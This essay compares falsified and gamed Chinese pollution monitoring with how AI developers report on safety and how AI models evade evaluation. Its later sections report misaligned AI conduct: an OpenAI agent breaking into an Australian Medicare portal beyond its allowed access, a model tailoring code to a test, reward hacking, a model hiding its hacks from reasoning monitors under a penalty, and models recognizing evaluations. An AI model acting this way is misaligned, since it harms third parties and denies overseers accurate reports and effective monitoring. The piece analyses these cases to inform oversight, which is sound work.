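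Liu's study suggests which deaths were easiest to adjust. It covers 13,350 accidents from July 2000 to the end of 2005 and compares provinces affected by the death ceilings with a control group, before and after the change. Reported deaths outside road traffic fell by about 42 percent relative to the control group, while road deaths showed no clear change. Liu argues that officials tend to report outcomes truthfully when rival officials can easily observe them. A crash on a public road is presumably easier to observe than an accident inside a mine.

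The provincial estimate for road deaths is too imprecise to rule out an equally large fall. The contrast is clearer in Liu's analysis of cities, where other deaths fell by about 32 percent and road deaths did not fall, but weaker in the monthly data. Safety may also have been easier to improve in mines and factories than on roads.

Fisman warned that if officials can manipulate a count of deaths, governments should worry even more about measures that leave more room for judgement. Many AI safety scores leave this room, because someone has to decide whether each of a model's answers is acceptable.

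### The sulfur target cost cities growth

The evidence on sulfur dioxide is more encouraging. In late 2005 the central government made sulfur dioxide cuts a main criterion for evaluating city mayors and party secretaries. Chen, Li and Lu (2018), in *Career concerns and multitasking local bureaucrats*, studied the effect with a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes in places that a policy affects strongly with changes elsewhere. They focused on cities in the Two Control Zones, where the government had applied stricter rules on acid rain and sulfur dioxide since 1998.

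The new evaluation system significantly reduced both sulfur dioxide emissions and economic growth. The fall in growth suggests that at least some of the emissions reduction was real, because false reporting alone would not slow the economy. Chen and colleagues conclude that officials in the control zones were willing to give up some growth to meet the stricter pollution target. The multitask model predicts this trade-off when a principal increases the reward for one of two competing tasks.

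Reported growth is an imperfect check, because the inspectors' formula for industrial water pollution had given officials a new reason not to exaggerate growth. Some of the fall in reported growth could reflect more honest reporting.

Satellites provided a check that local officials could not influence. In *Compliance efficiency and instrument choice*, Stoerk compared China's official sulfur dioxide figures with satellite data from NASA. The two disagreed at first, when the central government could not monitor emissions effectively. Between 2006 and 2008, provincial governments with higher targets greatly changed how they talked about air pollution. But over the full five years of the plan, the satellite data showed a fall of 11 percent, slightly more than the 10 percent target, while the official figure was 14.29 percent. Falsification may not explain the whole gap, because satellites measure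 the gas in the air, while the official figure estimates emissions from factories and power plants.

Sulfur dioxide suited a scored target well. Power plants could buy scrubbers, a proven technology. Once the central government could check emissions, running the scrubbers was a practical way to meet the target. An AI company told to reduce the risk of losing control of its models has no comparable equipment to buy, so its position is closer to the last row of the table.

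## Falsified pollution readings and misleading AI safety reports

Satellite data confirmed most of the fall in sulfur dioxide that China reported, but researchers who checked other Chinese pollution figures found many that looked false. They searched for suspicious patterns in the figures or compared them with readings from instruments that local officials did not control. Neither method can prove who lied. The best evidence of who did comes from criminal cases in Xi'an and Linfen.

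AI developers also report on their own safety, and some of their reports have misled people. The public cases so far involve mistakes, omissions and delays, but no invented figures.

### The missing days above the cut-off

From 2001 to 2010, cities earned credit for each "blue-sky day", when the air pollution index was no higher than 100. To calculate the index, a city averaged its stations' readings over 24 hours, converted the averages for PM10, sulfur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide into three scores, and reported the highest. Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, explain how the central government marked cities between 2006 and 2010. A city received all 20 points for air quality if more than 85 percent of its days qualified, and none if fewer than 30 percent did. In between, it received

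points = 20 × (share of blue-sky days − 30%) ÷ 55%

One more blue-sky day a year added about a tenth of a point. An official could gain that by changing a pollution reading from 102 to 100, a difference residents would never notice.

If officials do this often, they leave a gap in the data. Suppose two cities have identical air. One reports honestly. The other lowers 14 readings that were just above the cut-off, which for PM10 was 150 micrograms per cubic metre. These invented figures show the number of days each city reports at each level:

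```
PM10         Honest city            City that lowers readings
121–130      ██████████████ 28      ██████████████ 28
131–140      █████████████ 26       █████████████ 26
141–150      ████████████ 24        ███████████████████ 38
             - - - - - - - - - cut-off - - - - - - - - -
151–160      ███████████ 22         ████ 8
161–170      ██████████ 20          ██████████ 20
171–180      █████████ 18           █████████ 18
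```

The honest city's days tail off gradually. The other city has a spike just below the cut-off and a gap just above it. To measure the step, researchers fit a smooth curve to each side and compare the heights of the two curves at the cut-off:

θ = ln(height just above) − ln(height just below)

With the bars as a rough substitute for the curves, the step is ln(22 ÷ 24) = −0.09 for the honest city and ln(8 ÷ 38) = −1.56 for the other. The researchers then calculate whether chance could easily have produced a step that large. Essentially the same test revealed the bunching of workplace deaths just under the ceiling.

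In 2008, Andrews noticed that Beijing's air quality data showed an abrupt drop in the number of days scoring just above 100, the limit for a "blue-sky day". *Gaming in Air Pollution Data* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2013) found the same pattern in official figures from 37 large cities for 2000 to 2009. The drop grew larger after 2003, when cities began to need at least 80 percent blue-sky days to qualify as a "national environmental protection model city". Cities that won this title had been less likely to report a score just above 100 in the last quarter of the year if they were close to the required number of days.

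The formula for converting concentrations into index scores changes slope at certain points, including 100 for sulfur dioxide, so even accurate data would show a step there that could be mistaken for manipulation. Ghanem and Zhang avoided this problem by obtaining the confidential daily concentrations behind the index for 113 cities over ten years. They found a suspicious step in the PM10 data of 61 cities, or 55 percent of those they tested, compared with the five or six expected by chance. Beijing, Tianjin and Chongqing were among the 61, but Shanghai was not.

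Sulfur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide readings showed no such pattern. PM10 caused about 74 percent of the days that failed to qualify, while sulfur dioxide caused less than 10 percent and nitrogen dioxide almost none, so officials had little reason to change the figures for the two gases. An innocent quirk in how cities averaged or rounded their readings would probably have produced the step in all three pollutants, not just PM10.

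Ghanem and Zhang also paired similar cities in the same province and compared their reported air quality on days with similar visibility and weather. Suspicious differences were most common on clear days with little wind, when pollution does not blow away but residents can't easily see it.

### Could honest cities fail this test?

Some cities temporarily closed factories to gain blue-sky days. Ghanem and Zhang do not count this as manipulation, because it does reduce pollution. If an official closes factories to bring PM10 down to 140, some days will end up at 130 and others at 155 because of the weather. Many days may cluster below the cut-off, but the number of days at each pollution level should change gradually across it, without a sharp step.

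The possibility that cities exploited a loophole is harder to rule out. The rules required at least 18 hours of valid readings a day for the two gases but only 12 for particles, so a city could discard the worst hours by claiming that its equipment was faulty. The remaining readings would be genuine, but the daily average would be too low.

The test can also miss cities that falsified their readings. If officials subtracted the same amount from every reading, the whole distribution would shift down without leaving a gap at the cut-off. Ghanem and Zhang consider undetectable manipulation unlikely because officials had to report each day without knowing the rest of the decade's data, but subtracting a fixed amount doesn't require knowing that.

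Ghanem, Shen and colleagues later estimated that cities falsely reported an average of 8.5 blue-sky days a year, about 3.1 percent of the total. The published version of their study, *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation in China's Air Pollution Data* (2020), puts the share in Beijing at 4 to 16.8 percent, depending on the year. These estimates cover only readings that officials moved from slightly above the cut-off to below it, so they exclude any larger falsifications.

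The figures were still useful. Chen and colleagues found that the index rose and fell with visibility and with satellite measurements of haze. A reader could generally use it to tell a clean month from a dirty one, but not to check whether a city's last few reported blue-sky days were genuine.

In 2013, China switched to targets for average particle levels. This removed the cut-off that officials had exploited, along with the gap in the reported readings that had exposed them. Officials could now gain by lowering any reading, and they could lower readings most during the dirtiest hours.

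### Checking a city against the American embassy

Comparing a city's pollution readings with independent ones is one way to check them, but accurate monitors can give different readings if they are in different places. In 2015 Greenpeace and a Peking University research group said that Beijing's PM2.5 had averaged 98.57 micrograms per cubic metre in 2014, 15 percent above the official figure of 85.9. Dialogue Earth's *China promises crackdown on fake air quality data* gives a possible innocent explanation. The official figure was an average of 35 stations, and those in rural areas could have lowered it.

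Turiel and Kaufmann (2021), in *Evidence of air quality data misreporting in China*, looked for sudden changes in the difference between monitors instead. They compared hourly PM2.5 readings from city stations with those from American diplomatic buildings in five cities, from January 2015 to June 2017. By then, the city stations were automatic. For each city, the researchers estimated the usual relationship:

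American reading = a + b × average city reading

They then flagged hours when the American reading was unusually far from what this equation predicted. The threshold they chose would flag about one hour in a hundred by chance.

| City | Flagged hours expected by chance | Flagged hours found | Share in which the city's reading was too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 208 | 310 | 63.5% |
| Shenyang | 201 | 293 | 78.8% |
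| Shanghai | 196 | 189 | 48.7% |
| Guangzhou | 203 | 273 | 67.8% |
| Chengdu | 204 | 325 | 73.2% |

Every city except Shanghai had more flagged hours than expected, mostly because the city's reading was too low. Across the five cities, city readings were unusually low in about 940 hours, compared with about 506 expected by chance. The excess is only 0.4 percent of all the hours compared, but during the most polluted flagged hours, city stations reported between 18 and 41 percent less PM2.5 than the American monitors.

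The equation allows for a lasting difference between locations, so the result can't be due to American diplomatic buildings usually being in city centres, where the air tends to be dirtier. Faulty instruments or local weather could cause sudden changes, but would not obviously make the city's reading too low more often than too high.

Turiel and Kaufmann also tested their method on places where they thought they knew whether readings had been falsified. In Taiwan, where they did not suspect fraud, they compared five pairs of neighbouring stations and found no more flagged readings than chance would produce. They then tested two mainland cities, Xinyu and Xinyang, where people hired by officials had tampered with one station each in September and October 2017, stuffing cotton yarn into the instruments and spraying them with mist. For those months, the method flagged 106 readings in Xinyu,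 compared with about 71 expected by chance, and 93 in Xinyang, compared with about 57.

The researchers also found that city readings were more likely to be too low when the American monitors showed heavy pollution. They interpret this as a sign that officials deliberately hid the worst hours. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because an hour with an unusually high American reading is more likely to be flagged even if nobody cheats, and differences between two locations may also grow when smog is thick. But Guangzhou's air was generally cleaner than Shanghai's, so thick smog alone does not explain why Guangzhou failed the test and Shanghai passed.

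Earlier comparisons with American monitors had suggested that misreporting in Beijing stopped in 2013, and that official readings in the same five cities were no lower than the American ones between 2013 and 2015. Occasional tampering could still have occurred, since lowering a few hundred readings would barely change an average. Reported PM10 jumped 35 percent after automatic monitoring began, so the figures were probably much less accurate when local staff still handled them. The air was also getting cleaner, as even the American monitors recorded a fall in PM2.5 of more than 25 percent between 2013 and 2017.

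### Checking power plants from space

Power plants face a similar temptation when they measure their own emissions. On 1 July 2014, China cut its limit on sulfur dioxide in the exhaust of existing coal plants from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre in most regions. In "key regions", which were heavily polluted and densely populated, the limit fell to 50.

Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, compared readings from instruments in coal plants' chimneys with NASA satellite measurements of the air within 35 kilometres of each plant. To limit interference from other plants, they used 35 plants that each had at least half of the generating capacity in their area.

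Outside the key regions, the plants reported that sulfur dioxide fell by about 33 percent, and the satellite showed a fall of 21 percent. In the key regions, the plants reported a fall of 51 percent, but the satellite showed no change. (These are log points, which exaggerate large falls. A fall of 51 log points is about 40 percent.)

The satellite also detects sulfur dioxide from other sources, so it may understate a change at one plant. When Karplus and colleagues used only plants with at least 70 percent of local capacity, the two measures outside the key regions agreed almost exactly, at about 27 percent. Data from nearby factories showed no significant increase in emissions that could have hidden a real fall in the key regions. The result also held without the winter months, when heating boilers add to pollution.

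The sample for the key regions was small, and the satellite estimate has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. The estimate does not rule out a modest fall, but it conflicts with one as large as the plants reported. Plants could also have reported true readings but moved production to boilers that had no monitors. Plants in the key regions often reported much better compliance after a few weeks of missing data, while other plants did not. This pattern fits either falsified readings or a move to unmonitored boilers.

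Many plants reported exceeding the new limit. In the key regions, the share of hourly readings within the legal limit fell from 100 percent to around 50 percent after the limit was tightened. But plants also had good reason to cheat, because the stricter limit was expensive to meet and the penalties for falsifying data had historically been lower than those for exceeding the limit. The simple model of misreporting predicts the most lying under these conditions.

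### Cotton in Xi'an, hired tamperers in Linfen

The Xi'an case began in the city's Chang'an district. The environment ministry controlled the district's automatic monitoring station and had hired a Wuhan company to maintain it. In early February 2016, the station moved to the roof of a university building. According to a case summary on InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, the head of the district's monitoring unit used the move to get the key and memorize the password.

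The unit head, Li Sen, then stuffed cotton into the samplers to filter out particles. Caixin's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi'an Air Pollution Readings* (2018) reports that Li did this 12 times between 5 February and 6 March, and that three subordinates did it another 12 times on his instructions. Li told the court that He Limin, director of the district's environmental protection bureau, had ordered them "to do whatever it takes to push down pollution readings". The director claimed he had only gone along with it.

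Officials in Beijing noticed the falsified readings because they did not match those of nearby stations. On the evening of 5 March, the station's PM10 reading fell by 41 percent in three hours, while the average at nearby stations rose by 14 percent. The next afternoon, the station's reading more than doubled in an hour, while the others barely changed. Two of Li's subordinates deleted surveillance footage on 7 and 9 March, but the ministry had already found the low readings in an audit.

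In June 2017, a court sentenced Li to 22 months in prison, the director to 19 months and three others to 15 or 16 months. It convicted them of disrupting a computer system, reasoning that the samplers were part of one. By then, the false readings had entered the ministry's published rankings of 74 cities.

Officials in Yanliang, another district of Xi'an, had used the same method. Zhang Feng, who was in charge of the district's stations, took two sampling devices out of view of the security cameras and put cotton balls inside them. Two days later, the station recorded about 15 micrograms of PM2.5 per cubic metre, while other sites in the district recorded more than four times as much. Zhang received 19 months in prison, and the head of the district's environmental bureau received 17.

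Daniel Gardner, a historian at Smith College quoted by Radio Free Asia, suggested that the Xi'an officials wanted to avoid a summons to Beijing. Since late 2014, the ministry had been summoning local leaders who missed their environmental targets.

Linfen, a city in coal-producing Shanxi province, received such a summons in January 2017, after its sulfur dioxide levels exceeded 1,000 micrograms per cubic metre four times in a month. In March, the head of its environmental protection bureau, Zhang Wenqing, told an official to find ways to "beautify" the data. *China to get tough with environmental data manipulation* (Zou, 2018) reports that the people who tampered with the monitors were to receive 3,000 yuan a month, and masks, hats, helmets and gloves to hide their identities. Over the next year, they tampered with six stations about 100 times.

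The national monitoring centre noticed abnormal readings in March 2018 and told the ministry, which sent inspectors. On 30 May, a court sentenced Zhang and four others to between six months and two years in prison, and another 11 people to four to six months in a detention house. China Daily's *City told to correct problems of false air data* (2018) reports that the ministry also summoned the head of the city and criticized its leaders for failing to prevent the fraud, even though police had already detained someone in Linfen for interfering with monitoring.

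The authorities took about a month to detect the tampering in Chang'an but almost a year in Linfen. One possible reason is that the people in Linfen tampered with several stations, which left fewer accurate readings nearby for comparison. The threat of prison did not stop them. Courts began treating the falsification of environmental data as a crime in January 2017, before the tampering in Linfen began, and the tampering continued for nine months after the Xi'an sentences.

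These cases probably aren't typical, because officials who put cotton in one sampler are easier to catch than those who make small changes throughout a city. Companies also falsify data. Sixth Tone reported that a steel company in Tangshan faked its data with the help of the firm that monitored its emissions.

### What AI developers report about themselves

An AI developer usually knows far more about its models than anyone outside the company. Its staff run many of the safety tests and report the scores. They decide which incidents to disclose, and they describe training runs and internal uses of AI that outsiders cannot observe.

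AI safety reports can mislead people in several ways. An error is a false statement that the developer believes. An omission leaves out something that would change how readers understand the rest. A delay means true information arrives too late for people to act on it. Fabrication is deliberate falsification, as with the pollution readings in Xi'an and Linfen.

A safeguard can also fail without this showing in the developer's public account. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, uses filters to stop them from helping people build biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not cover these chats between May 2025 and April 2026, so anyone who assumed that they covered all of the models' conversations would have been wrong. Outsiders would have had little chance of discovering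 the problem, which Anthropic itself disclosed in August 2026, about four months after it ended.

The public version of the same August report omitted information that Anthropic gave privately to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic told the public that AI was making its own research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two versions differed. In Anthropic's private version, the central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

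METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and argued that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

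The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, so METR's finding is not evidence of fabrication. But readers learned only which side of the threshold the estimate fell on, not how close it was. China's count of blue-sky days had the same weakness, because a city received as much credit for a day with a pollution index of 99 as for a day with an index of 40.

METR has also found weaknesses in Anthropic's reasoning. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticized the February report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered a different report from the same month, was more positive and found that the company had generally presented its evidence clearly.

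Anthropic had some control over what METR published. It had the right to remove any part of an October review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, or to block its publication, but it did neither. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers cannot check them the way Turiel and Kaufmann could check public air quality data.

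### Three months to report a breach

The clearest example of delay involves OpenAI. On 19 June 2026, one of its internal agents, which lacked the usual safeguards of public versions, was researching medical spending in Australia. After failing to get non-public data from one government agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files.

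Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed what happened next from emails and text messages released in the Australian parliament:

| Date (2026) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing old agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
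| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

The first part of the delay may not have been deliberate, because OpenAI found the incident in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and may have been unaware of the breach for weeks. But it then waited at least 29 days to tell the agency. It sent the message to an address where the public reports security problems, and described the matter as a "security vulnerability". The Australian government added to the delay by taking another nine days to tell the prime minister's office.

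OpenAI's email disclosed that a model had read internal files and created a test file on the server. The company said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed personal information or patient records. But the Australian government could not address the weakness in its portal for almost three months because it did not know about it.

### No fabrication so far, but few ways to find it

None of these cases shows that Anthropic or OpenAI invented a safety result. This is somewhat reassuring, especially since METR saw a private version of Anthropic's report and could have noticed a contradiction. But researchers found suspicious air quality data by examining thousands of daily readings from many cities, and often had independent measurements to compare them with. There are far fewer AI safety reports, and the companies hold most of the evidence.

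The incentives also differed. Anthropic set its own threshold for research acceleration, and no government was using the result to decide whether to promote an official. A state-mandated target with a severe penalty would give a developer more reason to lie.

China's filing system sets a 90 percent pass mark for a chatbot's answers. The CAC could collect the scores from companies' reports and look for a gap just below 90 percent, but this test would not work as well as it did for air quality. A company that scored 88 percent would probably improve its model and test it again before filing, so the gap could appear even if every company told the truth. Officials would learn more by testing the model on their own secret questions and comparing the results with the company's score.

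## Improving only what the monitor measures

Officials who tamper with monitors risk prison, but they can improve a score without falsifying readings by cleaning up only the places, times or pollutants that a monitor covers. Beijing's government did this when it closed construction sites near its air monitors. This reduces some pollution, but air quality improves less than the score.

An AI developer can do much the same by training a model on questions like those in a safety test. Unlike smog, a model may also behave differently when it detects a test.

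### Cleaner air within three kilometres

The government scores a Chinese city's air by averaging the readings from its monitoring stations. These stations became automatic in three waves, in 2012, 2013 and 2014. This allowed Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring*, to study the effects of the change by comparing cities that had already switched with cities that had not.

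Ground stations could not measure pollution in the rest of the city, so the researchers used satellite-based estimates of PM2.5 for a grid covering all of China from 2008 to 2017. They compared grid squares within 3 kilometres of a station with unmonitored areas farther away. Before automation, pollution followed similar trends in both groups. Afterwards, it was 3.2 percent lower near the stations than expected from the trend farther away.

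For cities as a whole, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. *Effects of Automated Monitoring on Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a summary for policymakers, adds that the effect weakened steadily with distance and approached zero beyond about 120 kilometres. Cities seem to have cleaned up near the monitors and done less farther out. This pattern gives no sign that they pushed their pollution to the outskirts.

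A rough calculation shows how far a score and a city's air can drift apart. The national network began with about four stations per city. Four circles with a radius of 3 kilometres cover about 113 square kilometres, while a Chinese "city" usually includes a lot of countryside and might cover 10,000. If the air improved by 3.2 percent inside the circles and nowhere else, the city's score would improve by 3.2 percent, but the average over its whole area would improve by only

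3.2 percent × 113 ÷ 10,000 = 0.04 percent

The real difference was smaller because the benefit extended beyond the circles. People also tend to live near the stations, so a larger share of residents than of land benefited. Those residents were more often urban and well-off, since richer districts have more monitors.

City governments were fairly open about this. The researchers found 121 official documents from 72 cities that mentioned special measures near monitors, such as limits on coal use, dust control and traffic restrictions. Heat-detecting satellites also became 10.1 percent less likely to pick up industrial activity within 3 kilometres of a station, compared with unmonitored areas.

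Humidity near the stations also rose. This fits with cities spraying water around them, a common way to keep down dust, although humidity data cannot show where the moisture came from. Spraying mist on the instruments, as people did in Xinyu and Xinyang, falsifies the readings because the instruments no longer measure the surrounding air. Spraying the street outside may also lower the reading, but it does make the air in that street cleaner. The environmental code that took effect in August 2026 bans altering the conditions around a monitor. That might cover a water truck circling a station, but probably not the closure of a factory two kilometres away.

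The gap between monitored and unmonitored areas was larger in cities with a history of manipulating their data. This suggests that some officials who could no longer alter the data cleaned the air around the monitors instead. The gap was also larger in cities that had pollution targets and in those whose leaders had better promotion prospects than most in their province. It was smaller in provinces where residents were more active on environmental issues. Fisman and colleagues found that after the 2016 reform, local governments bought more from the firms that ran the monitoring stations. Officials would have less need to clean the air around a station if they could win over the firm that ran it.

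### Two sides of a river monitor

Rivers allow a sharper comparison because water flows in one direction. A monitoring station detects waste from factories upstream but not from those just downstream, even if both groups are in the same town and make the same products. An official who cares only about the reading has no reason to regulate the downstream factories.

*Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China*, by He, Wang and Zhang, compares factories just upstream and downstream of 161 water-monitoring stations, using data from 2000 to 2007. The government had chosen the sites mainly for the river's depth, speed and width, when the readings had little effect on local officials' careers. In 2003 it set targets for the stations and began to link officials' promotions to the readings.

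Factories just upstream of a monitoring station emitted 52 to 57 percent less chemical oxygen demand than those just downstream. They had one more wastewater treatment system on average and ran for about 200 fewer hours a year. They also produced at least 24 percent less from the same labour, equipment and materials. Only factories within about 5 kilometres of a station were affected, because pollution from farther upstream mostly disperses before it reaches the instruments.

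He and his co-authors then checked whether the productivity gap appeared where officials had a reason to care about the readings:

| Group of factories or stations | Productivity gap between upstream and downstream |
|---|---|
| Polluting factories, 2000–2002 | Close to zero |
| Polluting factories, from 2003 | Large |
| Factories in non-polluting industries | None |
| Cities whose party secretary was young enough for promotion | Large |
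| Cities whose party secretary was too old or nearly so | Small, and possibly due to chance |
| Automatic stations | Larger than at manual stations |

The last row is consistent with the evidence on air. Local officials find it harder to manipulate an automatic station, so they have more reason to clean the water that reaches it.

Upstream factories also paid more in pollution fees than downstream ones, even though they polluted less. The factories reported their own emissions, but the law barred officials from using those figures to punish polluters, so factories had little reason to lie. The researchers found no gap between upstream and downstream factories in emissions of sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, air pollutants that a water monitor does not measure.

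An earlier presentation of the research, *Environmental Regulation and Firm-Level Productivity* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2018), reproduces an internal order from December 2017 in which a city government told a list of polluting firms to close temporarily until readings at the city's three monitoring stations met the national standard. The order did not require the firms to fix anything before they reopened.

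The gap of more than 50 percent is a difference between neighbours, so it does not tell us how much China's total water pollution fell. According to official figures, industrial emissions of chemical oxygen demand fell by 27.6 percent nationwide between 2000 and 2007. But concentrating on upstream factories probably made this more expensive than necessary. In the simple model of misreporting, the cost of a real cut rises with its square. Suppose a river has two identical factories, one on each side of a station:

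- cutting 50 tons at the upstream factory costs ½c × 50² = 1,250c
- cutting 25 tons at each factory costs 2 × ½c × 25² = 625c

Both options keep 50 tons out of the river. The second costs half as much, but the station would register only half the improvement.

Monitoring still seems to have benefited much larger areas than the last few kilometres before a station. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) found that a new automatic station downstream reduced wastewater from upstream counties by 22 percent. Deaths from digestive diseases fell by about 2.3 per 10,000 people.

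Officials can also neglect pollutants that do not count toward the target. Chen, Kahn and colleagues found in *The Consequences of Spatially Differentiated Water Pollution Regulation in China* that rules for the Yangtze focused on chemical oxygen demand and gave officials little reason to reduce other, more harmful pollutants. Polluting industries also moved upstream because the rules were looser there, and their waste then harmed more of the people living along the river.

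Factories may also time their discharges. VoxChina's *Pollution in the Rain* describes reports of firms releasing wastewater when it rains, presumably because the rain dilutes it. People usually found out only when residents complained about the smell or colour of the water.

### Every sixth day in the United States

American local governments also face penalties based on monitor readings, though they have no promotion contracts with Washington. If a county's air pollution exceeds the national limits, its factories face stricter rules and more inspections, and the federal government can eventually block most new highway projects there.

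The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tracks particle pollution at more than 1,200 sites. In 1993, it estimated that a site cost about $41,000 a year to run every day but only about $21,000 to run every sixth day. The EPA therefore allows many sites to measure every sixth day, and it publishes the calendar in advance.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used NASA satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air on monitored days with the air on the other five days of each six-day cycle. Monitoring falls on a different day of the week each cycle, so weekday traffic could not explain a difference. Particle pollution was 1.6 percent lower on monitored days, roughly the usual difference between weekends and weekdays.

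When a county's recent pollution was close to the legal limit, the air was over 7 percent cleaner on monitored days, a much larger gap than the average. The same county showed almost no gap when its air had recently been clean. The gap also disappeared when the EPA retired a monitor, and Zou found none around sites that measured every day.

If pollution were 7 percent lower on monitored days than on other days all year, a monitor running every sixth day would understate average pollution by almost 6 percent, even if every reported reading were accurate. With a gap of 1.6 percent, the error would be about 1.3 percent.

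Local governments seem to have helped coordinate these reductions. Many cities issue public warnings on days with bad air, asking people to pollute less. Zou found that warnings in 346 cities and metropolitan areas were 10 percent more likely on days when the monitors were running. Such warnings are legitimate and may well protect people's health, but residents also need that protection on the other five days, when the monitors are off. Large gaps were also more common in areas with many makers of wood products, a polluting industry that often runs below full capacity and so may find it easier to adjust.

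Some American pollution monitors also seem to be shut down strategically. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 monitors and found clusters of suspicious shutdowns in 14 metropolitan areas.

### Training for the question bank

A safety test for a chatbot covers a tiny share of what people might ask it. A company that knows which questions the test covers can concentrate its safety work on them.

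Consider a chatbot that refuses 70 percent of the dangerous requests it receives. That would be far below the 95 percent refusal rate in China's standard. The company trains it on the 500 questions in its own bank until it refuses 98 percent of them, along with 98 percent of any similar requests. Suppose similar requests make up 5 percent of all the dangerous ones that users send. If the training has no effect on the rest, the chatbot's overall refusal rate becomes

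(0.05 × 98) + (0.95 × 70) = 71.4 percent

The chatbot's test score has risen by 28 points, so it now passes, but its refusal rate in ordinary use has risen by only 1.4 points. These numbers are invented, and the assumption that nothing carries over from the test is pessimistic. A model that learns to refuse one way of asking for help with a bomb may also learn to refuse others, just as the cleaner air in Chinese cities extended beyond 3 kilometres. If the training carried over completely, training for the test would simply make the model safer. A regulator would therefore mainly need to find out how much carries over, which a score on the original questions cannot show.

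The Chinese method leaves companies a lot of room to improve only what is measured, because they write their own test questions. Random sampling doesn't help if a company has trained its model on the whole question bank, and monthly updates help only if the new questions are of a different kind.

The regulators' own tests are harder to prepare for. But because officials use accounts that the company provides, the company can tell which requests come from them. It could apply stricter filters to those accounts, just as American cities could suppress pollution on the monitoring days listed in the EPA's calendar. This would deceive the regulator even if the officials recorded the model's answers correctly.

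Outsiders would find it hard to tell how common any of this is, because the filing procedure gives the question bank to regulators but not to the public. Outsiders could, however, test models that have completed a filing on requests the standard does not emphasize, such as help with malware or biological weapons, and compare the results with the models' scores on the 31 listed risks. A large difference would show that the scores are a poor measure of those dangers. It would not prove gaming, because the company may simply have worked on what the standard required and ignored the rest.

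AI models can also improve only what is measured. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a researcher asked Anthropic's Fable 5.2 to make some software run faster. The model moved an unusual amount of work outside the part of the program that the test measured, and tailored its solution to the test data. The measured part may have been faster, but someone using the software on other data would not have got the same benefit.

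### A penalty that silenced the reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of problems such as "reward hacking", in which a model exploits a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. For example, a model asked to fix a program might alter the tests so that the broken program passes.

If developers penalize a model whenever its reasoning mentions such a shortcut, the model can get a better score by either not taking shortcuts or not mentioning them.

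Google found evidence of the second in a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any model that Google released. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
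| Features of solutions that suggest hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks the model did not mention | Up from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The solutions suggested that hacking had become more common, but a developer who counted only suspicious words would have concluded, from an accurate count, that it had fallen by more than half.

The last two rows together give a rough idea of what happened. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and the number rose in line with the suspicious features, to 126, then the shortcuts it did not mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. On these assumptions, most of the 61 percent fall came from the model using fewer telltale words, not from its mentioning fewer shortcuts.

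In a comparable run, after Google had hidden the reasoning so that the penalty could no longer act on it, the amount of talk about hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop, although two runs are not much evidence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the case as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

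A government could easily make the same mistake on a larger scale. If it scored companies on how often their models' reasoning showed signs of misconduct, the companies would have a reason to train the models not to show them. Regulators would see better figures each year while gradually losing one of the few ways to notice misconduct. A water truck at least leaves the rest of the city's air unchanged, but this training makes the models' reasoning less useful for monitoring.

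### When a model recognizes the test

Air does not react to being monitored, so officials have to create any gap between monitored and unmonitored pollution themselves, for example by closing a factory, spraying a street or asking drivers to stay at home. These actions leave traces, including official documents, and satellites can measure the air where there is no monitor.

An AI model can behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. The nearest precedent is the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that recognized an emissions test and reduced a car's pollution only during the test. Nobody has to program an AI model to do this. A model that has learned to notice small details in its instructions may recognize a test because the scenario seems artificial or a temptation seems oddly convenient. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the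 British government's AI Security Institute, reports that a recent model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

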